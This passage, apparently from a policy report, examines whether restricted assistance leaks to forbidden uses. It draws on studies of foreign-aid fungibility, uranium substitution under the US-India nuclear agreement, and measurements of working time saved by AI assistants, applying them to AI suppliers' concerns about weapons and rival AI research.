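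Money can also stay in the sector it was given for without any enforcement. A central government grant tends to raise local government spending by more than an equal rise in local people's incomes would. Economists call this the flypaper effect, because the money sticks where it lands (Marć, 2015, *The impact of aid on total government expenditures*). Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, a paper on education and health aid, suggests that something similar happens when the officials who carry out a budget misjudge how much of the aid they are free to move. Finance ministries also cannot cut spending in response to projects they don't know about.

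### Estimates from national budgets

The early evidence came from single countries. Pack and Pack (1990), in an earlier paper also called *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, applied models of the fiscal relations between levels of government in the United States to Indonesia. They found that the Indonesian government largely spent aid as the donors intended. It did not tax less because of the aid, or divert the aid to running costs unrelated to development. In *Foreign aid and the question of fungibility*, Pack and Pack (1993) found the opposite in the Dominican Republic, where the government's reallocations thwarted the donors' intentions.

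Even the Indonesian result is disputed. Sugema and Chowdhury (2005), in *Aid and fiscal behaviour in Indonesia*, found that aid for development projects also raised the government's routine spending, which suggests that the aid freed money for other uses.

To find out which response was more common, Feyzioglu and colleagues pooled annual data from 14 developing countries for 1971 to 1990. They had no figures on grants by sector, so they used concessionary loans, which have easier terms than market loans. The table shows their estimates of how much government spending on a sector rose with an extra dollar of loans for that sector, and the values of φ calculated from them. The true φ could plausibly lie up to two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

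| Sector | Rise in spending per extra dollar of loans | Estimated φ | Standard error of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and communications | $0.92 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Energy | $0.36 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Agriculture | −$0.05 | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| Education | $1.55 | −0.60 | 1.58 |
| Health | −$0.31 | 1.33 | 1.18 |

Transport loans stayed almost entirely in transport. The paper gives no firm explanation, but notes that many of these loans required the government to pay a large part of the cost itself. Transport projects are also hard to scale down, since a government with a bridge loan cannot save money by building half the bridge. In contrast, about two-thirds of the energy loans and apparently all of the agricultural ones worked like unrestricted revenue.

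The paper also lists education among the sectors where governments diverted loans, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The estimate in the table is compatible with any φ from 0 to 1. The paper relies instead on a calculation using public investment figures, which put φ at 1.57. The same calculation using central government spending gave −2.99. Since φ should lie between 0 and 1, results this erratic are a good reason to ignore the education finding. The health estimate is no more reliable, because health received only a third of one per cent of all concessionary lending.

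The effect on total government spending also varied with the group of countries studied. An extra dollar of aid raised spending by 95 cents in the 14 countries, but by only 33 cents in a larger group of 38.

### Aid that never enters the budget

In *Fungibility and off-budget aid*, a blog post for Oxford's Centre for the Study of African Economies, Van de Sijpe explains a flaw in the usual test of whether aid displaces government spending. Suppose a donor builds a hospital with its own contractors and the government does nothing in response. The country has one more hospital, so the aid has displaced nothing. But the donor's money never appears in the government's accounts, so recorded health spending does not rise. A researcher who expects it to rise by a dollar for each dollar of aid will wrongly conclude that the government cut its own health spending by the same amount.

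The test therefore needs different benchmarks for the two kinds of aid. Without displacement, each dollar of on-budget aid, which passes through the government's accounts, raises recorded spending by a dollar. Off-budget aid, which the donor spends directly, leaves recorded spending unchanged if there is no displacement and lowers it by a dollar for each dollar of aid if displacement is full.

Off-budget aid is too large to ignore. *Aid and Government Fiscal Behavior* (Morrissey, 2015) gives averages for a group of sub-Saharan African countries in the 2000s. Donors reported aid worth 16% of GDP, and the governments raised revenue worth 21%. Together these could have funded spending of 37% of GDP, but the governments spent only 23%. In Kenya between 1964 and 2004, the aid in the government's budget rarely exceeded 3% of GDP, while donors reported more than 6%.

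Van de Sijpe separated on-budget from off-budget aid for 108 countries between 1990 and 2003. The study used sector programme aid, which one government transfers to another, as its measure of on-budget aid. It used technical cooperation as its measure of off-budget aid, because this consists of training, scholarships and consultants that donors usually pay for directly. Technical cooperation made up more than 70% of education aid and about 40% of health aid.

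When programme aid and technical cooperation were not separated, aid appeared to displace much of governments' own spending. When health aid rose by 1% of GDP, public health spending rose by only 0.26%, and education aid had no visible effect on education spending. When the two were separated, a dollar of programme aid was associated with an extra $1.21 of public spending in education and 84 cents in health, both close to the full dollar. The estimates for technical cooperation were within a cent of zero in both sectors, so there was no sign that it displaced government spending.

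Some of these results are more reliable than others. For technical cooperation, the education estimate makes displacement of more than about 17 cents per dollar unlikely, while the health estimate is consistent with more than 60 cents. When Van de Sijpe added measures of corruption and the rule of law, the health estimate moved to about 25 cents of displacement. The programme aid results depend heavily on a few countries. Without Lesotho, the education figure drops from $1.21 to 82 cents, and without Tonga it rises to $1.51. When Van de Sijpe left out the most influential countries and compared changes from one year to the next, the estimates for both sectors turned negative but were imprecise.

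How to interpret the result for technical cooperation also depends on whether that aid is off-budget. If a fifth of it passed through the government's accounts, each dollar of aid should have raised recorded spending by 20 cents, and an estimate of zero would mean that the government had withdrawn 20 cents of its own money.

The same problem affected the best-known estimate for health aid, which Lu and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2010. Using data on 111 countries from 1995 to 2006, they found that in the long run a government cuts its own health spending by about a dollar for every dollar of health aid. They calculated a government's own spending by subtracting aid from its recorded health spending. Suppose a government spends $100 million of its own money on health, and a donor builds a $30 million clinic without going through the treasury. The government's accounts show $100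 million. Subtracting the aid leaves $70 million, so the government appears to have cut its spending by the full value of the clinic even though it cut nothing.

Van de Sijpe reanalysed the *Lancet* data under different assumptions about the size of off-budget aid. According to CSAE, plausible assumptions often produced estimates of modest or zero displacement, even in the long run. Morrissey also objects that Lu and colleagues had to impute about 40% of the observations on governments' own health spending. Morrissey still calls the study careful and important, but its finding of full displacement is too fragile to use as a general estimate.

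### Total spending and cuts in aid

Marć studied total government spending in 118 countries between 1980 and 2012. In the annual data, an extra dollar of aid raised spending by 8 cents in the same year and by 22 cents in the long run. When Marć averaged the data over periods of three to five years, the long-run effect rose to between 33 and 49 cents. On-budget aid had a larger effect, of 27 to 59 cents depending on the method. Off-budget aid had no clear effect, as one would expect if it displaced little government spending. Marć treated all aid other than technical cooperation as on-budget, although some of it was not, so the true effect of on-budget aid is probably larger.

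These estimates measure how aid affects a government's total spending, while the sector studies measure how it affects spending in particular sectors. If a government moved all its freed health money to the army, its total spending would still rise by the full amount of the aid, and Marć's measure would show no displacement. If it used the freed money to cut taxes, the measure would show full displacement, although the army had gained nothing. An earlier version of the paper, *New Evidence on Fungibility at the Aggregate Level* (2012), found that about 80% of aid replaced government spending in the short run, and suggested that donors might be wasting the resources they put into earmarking. That doesn't follow, because donors earmark aid to influence which services a government pays for, which total spending doesn't show.

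Marć also tested whether governments respond differently when aid falls, and found no clear evidence that they do. If the response is symmetrical, a government that loses aid partly makes up for it by raising more revenue or borrowing more. A government that loses earmarked aid might also take back some of the money that the aid had freed for other uses, though this would not be visible in total spending figures. The test covers ordinary changes in aid budgets up to 2012. Governments might respond differently if a donor abruptly closed its largest programmes, particularly if they could not borrow.

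### What the government would have spent

Nobody observes what a government would have spent without the aid, so researchers infer it from other years and other countries. This would be fairly easy if donors distributed aid at random, but they give it for reasons that also affect budgets. If a drought cuts tax revenue, the government may reduce health spending just as donors send more health aid, and it will look as if the aid caused the reduction. Donors may also favour countries whose governments neglect health, which would make it look as if aid caused the low spending. Sugema and Chowdhury found that aid to Indonesia mainly responded to gaps in the government's finances.

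Sometimes donors want the government to save the money. Morrissey describes research on Ghana, where the International Monetary Fund (IMF) required the government to reduce its domestic borrowing as aid increased. Public investment rose by less than the aid, which would count as evidence of fungibility in a standard test, but the government was doing what it had agreed to do. In Senegal, too, aid was associated with lower borrowing and had no significant effect on total spending.

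Looking at a single country's projects avoids some of these problems. Van de Walle and Cratty (2005), in *Do Donors Get What They Paid For?*, argued that economists had typically studied national totals even though the relevant decisions were increasingly local. Van de Walle and Mu (2007) examined a project to improve rural roads in Vietnam. According to Morrissey's summary, they found that some of the aid the donor intended for roads in one province appeared to support roads in another.

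Health aid to Vietnam followed a similar pattern. *Fungibility and the Impact of Development Assistance* (2008), a World Bank paper, found that the aid did not seem to move between health and other sectors but did move between provinces. If the government responds to a project in one province by spending more in the others, those provinces benefit too, so comparing provinces with and without the project understates what the aid achieved. A standard comparison showed no significant effect on infant deaths, whereas the paper's new method showed about 4 fewer deaths per 1,000 live births.

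The strongest design comes from Malawi, where researchers writing for AidData ran an experiment with 460 members of parliament and local councillors. Each politician chose which schools in their constituency would receive real supplies. The researchers first told some of the politicians about foreign aid projects at those schools. Politicians who learned of a project were 22–29% less likely to give that school anything. Because the researchers chose at random whom to tell, neither poverty nor donors' preferences can explain the difference.

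The politicians who knew about the aid were no more likely than the others to favour their supporters or their relatives' schools. Many of them said they wanted to help schools that donors had overlooked. The experiment shows that politicians move resources away from places that already have help, but because they could only choose between schools, it could not have detected a transfer from education to another part of the budget.

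The evidence from both Vietnam and Malawi suggests that recipients often move resources to a close substitute. A donor who cares about one village will see this as a failure, but it may not matter to one who wants better rural roads in general. Someone who wants to keep resources away from an army needs to know how often recipients move them from civilian to military use.

### Aid and military spending

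Feyzioglu and colleagues wrote their paper partly because donors feared that development aid was paying for armies. They tested whether defence spending in the 14 countries rose with loans for civilian sectors, controlling for the military spending of neighbouring countries. They concluded that their data did not support this fear.

This is weaker reassurance than it sounds. In the same regression, governments spent about 11 cents of each additional dollar of other resources on defence, so even fully fungible civilian loans should have raised defence spending by only about 11 cents per dollar lent. The estimates for the five sectors in the table were all positive but not statistically different from zero, and their standard errors, roughly 25 cents or more, are too large to distinguish 11 cents from zero. Only the estimate for loans to other sectors was precise enough to rule out an effect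 of 11 cents.

The 11-cent figure is more informative than the test because it can be used to estimate roughly how much a civilian loan adds to a military budget. With φ at 0.65, a $100 energy loan acts like $65 of unrestricted revenue. If the government spends that money as it spends other revenue, about $7 goes to defence. The other $58 pays for schools, salaries and other government spending, including some energy.

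This figure is an average from a small sample that ended in 1990. A government fighting or preparing for a war may put far more of its spare money into the army. It may also record military spending under other headings, which would hide the transfer from this kind of test. For donors worried about a particular army, that government's recent budgets are therefore a better guide than the average.

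### Displacement that does no harm

Morrissey reviewed about ten years of research and concludes that economists have overstated how fungible aid is, and that aid does not appear to be less effective where it is fungible. Off-budget aid explains much of the overstatement. The second conclusion relies partly on Pettersson (2007), who studied 57 countries and estimated that on average about two-thirds of aid for social services went to other uses. Pettersson found no evidence that aid did less for growth and welfare in countries where more of it went to other uses.

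Those country estimates were very imprecise. For a fifth of the countries, the data were compatible with both full displacement and none. Estimates this imprecise would probably fail to predict growth even if displacement reduced it, so the absence of a link is only weak evidence that displacement is harmless.

Rana and Koch (2022) take a more positive view of fungibility in *Can fungibility of development aid lead to more effective achievement of the SDGs?* In their example, a government receives aid for health and moves some of its own health budget to education. If schools needed the money more, the country ends up better off than if the government had followed the donor's wishes. In data from 35 poorer countries, they found that such transfers sometimes coincided with improvements in the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and health.

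These arguments assume that the donor and the recipient want roughly the same things. A donor who wants healthier and better-educated people has little reason to mind if a ministry moves money from clinics to schools. But the recipient's freedom to follow its own priorities is the problem for a supplier trying to keep its help away from weapons or repression. Morrissey's conclusion is therefore useful to a supplier of AI mainly as a warning against overestimating displacement. It gives the supplier no reason to worry less about the part of the benefit that does reach forbidden work.

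Donors have responded to displacement by paying more attention to the recipient's whole budget. Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu recommended linking aid to an overall spending programme that gives enough to the most important sectors. Some donors go further and provide general budget support, which the government can spend like its own revenue. Morrissey argues that donors choose this only when they already approve of how the government divides its budget. Donors who provide budget support give up control over how the money is spent, so they rely on choosing a suitable recipient.

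### From aid to AI access

Technical cooperation is the kind of aid most like access to a hosted AI model. A donor that sends an accountant to a health ministry provides a service and pays the accountant itself, so the ministry receives no cash that it could pass to the army. Van de Sijpe's low estimates of fungibility for technical cooperation are therefore encouraging for suppliers of AI. But the estimates are probably low partly because of conditions that are missing when a company buys a model. A finance ministry may not know what a donor's consultants are doing, and may never have planned to hire any. A company that buys a model to cut its payroll costs knows what it was spending before and expects to spend less.

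The low estimates apply better to donated access for work the recipient was not already paying for. A supplier can check this before offering the model by asking what the recipient spends on the task.

The military estimate also suggests one plausible value for the share of freed labour that moves in the earlier engineer-month illustration. If an organisation spreads its savings over all its departments, as the 14 governments seem to have done with new revenue, the weapons department gets only its usual share.

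Budget studies are least helpful on know-how. Most aid pays for roads, medicines, teachers' salaries and the like, which leave little that a defence ministry can reuse. Technical cooperation leaves more, because it trains people. If a donor trains a statistician for the health service who later joins the army, health spending need not change, so a study of displacement would not detect the transfer. Estimates of displacement are lowest for technical cooperation, but this is also where they miss the most reuse of aid.

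A health service that uses an AI model can gain software as well as trained staff. It loses a statistician who joins the army, but it can give the army a copy of the software and keep using the original.

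## Nuclear fuel for India's civilian reactors

Unlike software, a tonne of uranium can go into only one reactor. Analysts can therefore calculate how much of its own uranium a country could move to weapons when foreign suppliers fuel its power stations. Critics of a nuclear agreement between the United States and India did this calculation in 2006, and later estimates of India's arsenal provide a partial check on it.

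### The agreement and the division of India's reactors

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the United States and other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict nuclear trade, and for three decades India could buy very little uranium or reactor technology abroad. India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

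On 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would work to resume civilian nuclear trade. The suppliers exempted India from some of their rules in September 2008, and the agreement took effect that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. That same month, the French company AREVA agreed to supply 300 tonnes of uranium.

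In return, India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones. Rajaraman (2008), in *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks*, lists 22 power reactors that India was running or building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could already inspect six of them. India offered to open eight of the other sixteen to inspection, in stages up to 2014, and kept the remaining eight closed. It also kept inspectors out of Dhruva, a reactor that makes plutonium for weapons, and an unfinished fast breeder reactor, a type that can produce more plutonium than it consumes. It promised to shut CIRUS, its other source of weapons plutonium, in 2010. India could use imported uranium only in the inspected reactors and had to fuel the military ones from its own mines.

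### The critics' calculation

Joseph Cirincione of the Center for American Progress warned that American fuel would free India's limited uranium for weapons. He thought India could then make several dozen bombs a year, up from six to ten. *Atoms for War?* (Tellis, 2006), which defends the agreement, quotes this warning and others like it.

India was short of uranium. *India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (2007), a report from the US government laboratory PNNL, describes power reactors running further and further below capacity for lack of fuel. According to Charles Ferguson's *Reshaping the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal to Lessen the Nonproliferation Losses* (Arms Control Today, 2008), India mined about 300 tonnes of uranium a year and needed about 475. Power reactors needed 430 tonnes of that, and new ones would soon need another 140. Military uses took the other 45 tonnes, most of it for the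 CIRUS and Dhruva reactors and the rest for submarine fuel.

On these figures, after military uses, 255 tonnes remain for power reactors that will need 570, so each reactor gets about 45% of the fuel it could use. At Tellis's estimate of 30 tonnes each, the eight reactors that India offered to open would need about 240 tonnes and would get about 107. Once they run on imports, India can use those 107 tonnes elsewhere.

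To turn the 107 tonnes of uranium into bombs, India would have to put them through a reactor that inspectors don't visit. All of these reactors make plutonium, but the best plutonium for weapons comes from fuel that operators remove early, before unwanted isotopes build up. This wastes most of the fuel's energy. By Tellis's figures, a 220-megawatt reactor uses 30 tonnes of uranium a year when it runs for electricity. When it runs for weapons, it uses 203 tonnes and makes 178 kilograms of plutonium. Each kilogram therefore requires about one extra tonne of uranium. The 107 tonnes would yield about 110 kilograms, enough for 22 warheads a year at 5 kilograms each.

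Mian, Nayyar and colleagues studied the question in more detail in *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (2006). Their July 2006 draft, *Fissile material in South Asia and implications of US-India nuclear deal*, estimated that India could make an extra 60 to 100 kilograms of plutonium a year in its power reactors. It concluded that the agreement would let India raise its total output from about 7 weapons' worth of plutonium a year to between 40 and 50. The table breaks down that total, again at 5 kilograms per warhead.

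| Source of plutonium | Kilograms a year | Warheads a year | Depends on uranium freed by imports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhruva | 20–25 | 4–5 | No |
| Fast breeder reactor | 130–140 | 26–28 | No |
| Power reactors run for weapons | 60–100 | 12–20 | Yes |

More than half of the total comes from the breeder, which India was building anyway. Rajaraman, who had co-written the 2006 study, pointed out that the part of the breeder that makes weapons plutonium needs only depleted uranium, of which India had plenty. Negotiators could have limited the breeder's contribution by insisting on inspections, but withholding fuel from the civilian reactors would not have reduced it. Even on the critics' figures, fungibility accounts for at most 20 of the 40 to 50 warheads.

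### Tellis's reply

Tellis, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, first argued that India was limiting its production of weapons-grade plutonium by choice. India was separating only 24 to 40 kilograms a year, although its three reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, could handle far more fuel than they were getting. Tellis reasoned that a government that wanted as many bombs as possible would have made more plutonium.

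The spare reprocessing capacity is poor evidence of restraint. Most of it was in two plants that served the power reactors and, as Rajaraman noted, reportedly ran far below their nominal capacity. The third plant could probably handle everything that CIRUS and Dhruva produced, so the size of those two reactors limited how much weapons-grade plutonium India could make. A better sign of restraint is that India already had about a dozen power reactors closed to inspectors and, according to Tellis, had never considered devoting them entirely to weapons.

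Tellis's second empirical claim was that uranium supply did not limit the weapons programme, so a shortage could not explain why India held back. CIRUS and Dhruva needed 31 to 38 tonnes of uranium a year, compared with 478 for the power reactors. India's most certain reserves came to about 41,000 tonnes after losses in mining and processing. Tellis calculated that India could devote a quarter of the core of each closed power reactor to weapons, run all its other reactors as usual, and still need less than 36,000 tonnes over the reactors' remaining lives. That would yield enough plutonium for more than 2,000 warheads.

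But the critics were worried about how much uranium India could produce each year, which depends on more than its reserves. Tellis blamed the annual shortage on a lack of mills. India's only mill processed 2,090 tonnes of ore a day. Over 300 days, with 0.06% uranium in the ore and 80% recovery, that gives 301 tonnes of uranium. A second mill would raise output to 733 tonnes, above the 654 that Tellis expected India to need, so the shortage could end within several years. But it lasted longer, and Jitendra Singh, a minister in the government that took office in 2014, told Parliament that domestic supply still did not match demand.

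Tellis had a stronger argument that does not depend on the mills. Power companies can burn coal instead of uranium, but bomb makers have no substitute for it, so a government that is short of uranium will cut electricity first. Ferguson reported that India did this, keeping CIRUS and Dhruva fully fuelled while it reduced power production. Those two reactors already had all the uranium they could use, so imports could not have increased their output.

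Uranium could still have limited a bigger programme that used the power reactors. At five extra tonnes per warhead, each bomb would use as much uranium as a 220-megawatt reactor burns in two months. Imports reduce the effect of that loss but don't remove it. Even if India gave its closed power reactors all 255 tonnes left after military uses, they would have less than the 300 or so that Ferguson expected them to need. Refuelling was also an obstacle. Tellis estimated that the refuelling machines would have to work at nearly five times their normal rate for these reactors to produce weapons plutonium, or two and a half times if India used only a quarter of the core. Rajaraman also doubted that the machines could keep up, and called the freed-uranium argument "not completely convincing". He thought that if India wanted still more plutonium, it would do better to build new reactors for the purpose.

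Tellis's last argument answers critics who said the agreement would violate the NPT, which forbids members to help countries such as India make nuclear weapons "in any way". He replied that all resources are fungible to some degree. Selling India oil or clean coal technology also reduces its need for uranium in power stations, so the critics' reading of the treaty would forbid all trade with India. No government accepts that reading, and the treaty allows nuclear exports to inspected facilities.

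This is a good answer to anyone who would prohibit every benefit, however small. It fails against a critic who objects only to large benefits, because imported uranium can replace Indian uranium tonne for tonne, while most other goods free very little Indian uranium. A total ban is also not always absurd, as the near-total US ban on services to the PKK shows. A ban on trade with India seems absurd because it would harm more than a billion people. That harm is a reason to tolerate some leakage, but it does not show that the leakage is small.

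### India's arsenal since the agreement

Tellis estimated that India had enough plutonium for 65 to 91 simple weapons in 2006. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, put the arsenal at 80 to 100 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had reached about 190 by January 2026, up from 180 a year earlier (ThePrint, *Small spike in India nuclear stockpile*, 2026). In September, the Federation of American Scientists also estimated about 190, including 30 warheads for missiles still in production (DT Next, *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads*).

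This is growth of about 7 warheads a year from the middle of the 2012 range, the same as the rate at which Mian and colleagues said India was producing plutonium before the agreement. Growth of 40 a year would have added more than 500 warheads over the same period.

Plutonium is a fairer test, because India doesn't have to turn all of it into warheads. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* page estimates India's weapons-grade stock at 0.7 tonnes, give or take 0.16 tonnes. Mian and colleagues estimated about 0.5 tonnes in 2006. If India had made even 60 extra kilograms a year in its power reactors from 2010 to 2024, it would have added more than 0.8 tonnes, well outside the current estimate's margin of error.

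These estimates would miss secret production in a power reactor, however, because the panel attributes all the weapons-grade plutonium to CIRUS and Dhruva. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) also uses evidence about missiles, aircraft and submarines, which provides some check. A hidden stock of plutonium is possible, but the forces outsiders can observe do not suggest one.

The largest item in the critics' total was the breeder reactor. India had planned to start it in 2010, but it did not sustain a chain reaction until 6 April 2026, according to CISS, a Pakistani research centre.

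India's uranium imports grew far beyond the first French shipment. According to Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022), India bought about 4,558 tonnes from Kazakhstan and 2,988 from Canada in three years. That is about 2,500 tonnes a year, roughly ten times what the eight newly opened reactors would burn, so much of it probably went into reserve. However much India imported, it could free only the domestic uranium it would otherwise have put into those reactors, just as a health grant larger than the government's own health budget can free no more than that budget.

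There is also little sign of a surplus of domestic uranium. IndiaSpend's *Can Modi's Nuclear Deal Clean Up India's Air?* reports that domestic uranium could fuel only 2,400 of India's 5,780 megawatts of nuclear capacity. The eight closed power reactors have a capacity of about 2,350 megawatts, so running them for electricity would have used nearly all of that uranium.

### Why growth alone proves little

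India's nuclear arsenal roughly doubled between 2012 and 2026. Zahir Kazmi, an adviser at Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, which manages that country's nuclear weapons, argued in a July 2026 piece for CISS that imported fuel had indirectly helped India expand "without breaching the agreement's formal terms". That is possible, but Kazmi gives no figures for how much uranium India moved to its weapons program.

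India could have reached 190 warheads without shifting any uranium from civilian to military use. Rajaraman estimated that it had enough weapons-grade plutonium for 130 warheads in 2008, and the Dhruva reactor has since made enough for four or five more each year, which brings the total to over 200. India also had other reasons to expand its arsenal, including new missiles and submarines and the growth of China's arsenal, which Kristensen and Korda put at about 620 warheads. Pakistan has about 170 warheads, although nuclear suppliers never gave it a similar exemption.

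The growth of India's arsenal can't be attributed to the imports without knowing what India would have done without them. It might have burned more coal, opened mines faster and made just as many bombs. Even if the arsenal had stayed flat, the imports might still have contributed to it, because India might otherwise have cut its weapons production. A sharp rise in the next few years would be especially easy to attribute wrongly to the imports, since the breeder can now add plutonium for more than 25 warheads a year without any imported fuel.

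### What inspectors can detect

IAEA inspectors can count imported fuel as it enters a reactor and check that the used fuel is still there. If the records match, they have good evidence that India did not divert the fuel. Substitution is harder to detect because it involves India's own uranium, in mines and reactors that the inspectors are not allowed to enter. The records for imported fuel would look the same whether India moved 107 tonnes of its own uranium a year to weapons or none.

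India keeps its uranium production secret, and Tellis wrote that even the auditors of the state mining company could not see the figures. If outsiders knew how much fuel each closed power reactor received, they could spot one using nearly seven times the normal amount, a strong sign that it was making plutonium for weapons. They would still have to estimate how much plutonium India would have made without imports.

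Substitution also weakens one of the agreement's supposed benefits, a cut in the reactor-grade plutonium that India's power reactors produce without inspection. This plutonium is worse for weapons but usable. Ferguson calculated that opening eight reactors to inspectors would cut uninspected output by about a third, which would be true if all sixteen reactors had enough fuel. But if India kept mining 300 tonnes of uranium a year, it could burn the same 255 tonnes in eight uninspected reactors as it would have in sixteen, and produce about as much plutonium.

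A cap on India's total production of weapons material would have made it unnecessary to trace the uranium, much as a donor can require a government to maintain its own health budget. Ferguson wanted the United States to press for such a cap and suggested that commercial satellites could verify the shutdown of a plutonium reactor. Tellis thought India would give up nuclear trade rather than accept a permanent limit. The agreement therefore restricted how India used foreign fuel but not how many bombs it made. An end-use promise for AI chips similarly covers only those chips.

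## Working time saved by AI assistants

Permitted use of an AI model mostly frees working time, which is harder to measure than uranium. The engineer-month illustration depends on how much time the model saves on permitted work and how much of that time the organisation then moves to forbidden work. Researchers have measured the saving, though with wide margins of error, but they know less about how the saved time is used. Workers seem to keep most of it within their own jobs, but the studies cover ordinary employers that have no weapons department to move staff to.

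### Trials with programmers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in a trial in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers take 19% longer to complete tasks. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because many programmers have since moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can do much of a task on their own. In February 2026, METR published the results of a second trial, which began in August 2025 (METR 2026). It recruited ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on their own open-source projects. They listed more than 800 tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

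The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so it is possible that AI saved no time in either group.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Other programmers declined to take part, and METR may have made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that the results were only very weak evidence of how much the tools had improved, and began redesigning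 the study.

Asking programmers how much time they save is a poor substitute for measuring it. Those in the first trial believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down (Dubach, 2026). In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey of the company's staff, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about a fourfold gain reported by staff, since readers could not tell what Anthropic had asked or how long people had spent answering.

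The saving also depends on how much of a programmer's job is writing code. According to Dubach, writing code is 25–35% of the work of producing software. A tool that halves the time spent writing code would save 12.5–17.5% of the job, and one that made it instantaneous would save 25–35%. Agents that also test and document the code can save more, but they don't save the time people spend in meetings deciding what to build.

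### Stronger models and everyday work

The models have improved a great deal since the second trial. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report, tested models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take skilled people 27 hours.

An engineer doesn't necessarily save 27 hours, or half of that, each time, because someone has to write the instructions, check the result and redo the failures. Checking takes longer when the work calls for judgement than when a test suite can do it. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

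AI models also appear less capable in everyday work at AI companies than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI had recorded and 41 times what Google had. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A substandard draft can still save time, but less if a colleague has to find and fix its mistakes.

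### The Bun and GitHub rewrites

Engineers who have used agents to rewrite whole programs report much larger savings. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to convert Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

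Neither project had a second team rewrite the same program without AI, so the estimate that this would have taken a year or two is a guess by someone who had just finished the work with AI. Engineers are also more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than about one they abandoned. Rewrites suit AI unusually well, because the agent can use the old program to see what the new one should do and to test its work. Someone building a new payroll system, by contrast, first has to find out what the payroll clerks need.

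Even an accurate estimate of the time saved would not show how much labour the projects freed. If GitHub would never have had a team spend a year or two on the rewrite, the model let it do an extra project but freed nobody for other work. The $120,000 bill also has to be subtracted from any saving, and it equals six engineer-months if an engineer costs $20,000 a month.

### Where the saved time goes

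In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked their answers to employment records. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, or roughly an hour of a 37-hour week. Most said they spent the saved time on other work, and few reported taking longer breaks. The records showed no significant change in earnings or hours in any occupation, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 1%.

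The surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, so 3% is probably too low for the tools of 2026. How workers used the saved time may be a better guide to the present. They put it back into the same jobs, doing extra or better work that the records don't measure. They did not go home earlier, and there is no sign that employers cut their hours.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment, supports the same conclusion. It covered 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, some of whom were randomly assigned access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The study detected no change in the number or mix of tasks that people did. At least some of the time saved therefore became free time, which an employer cannot move to another department.

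Programmers in METR's study described other uses for the time. With AI, some wrote more tests or documentation, some took on different kinds of tasks, and others worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. These uses count as more or better open-source software, but they don't free a programmer to work for another employer.

Small time savings are also hard to move to other work. If 100 payroll programmers each save 3% of their time, the firm gains the equivalent of three people, but no individual programmer is free to transfer. The firm would have to merge jobs or leave vacancies unfilled, then spend the saved wages on weapons engineers. That takes longer than a six-month experiment, and a survey of individual workers might miss it because the change would appear in the hiring budget. Neither study tracked staff or money between departments, so their results support a low r,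 the share of freed labour that moves, only in the short run.

### Whether saved time speeds up AI research

Unlike most employers, AI developers may want to use the time that AI assistants save for research into better models. A rival laboratory could use a supplier's model to write billing software, then move the engineers this frees to work on its own models. Some suppliers worry about this as much as they worry about weapons.

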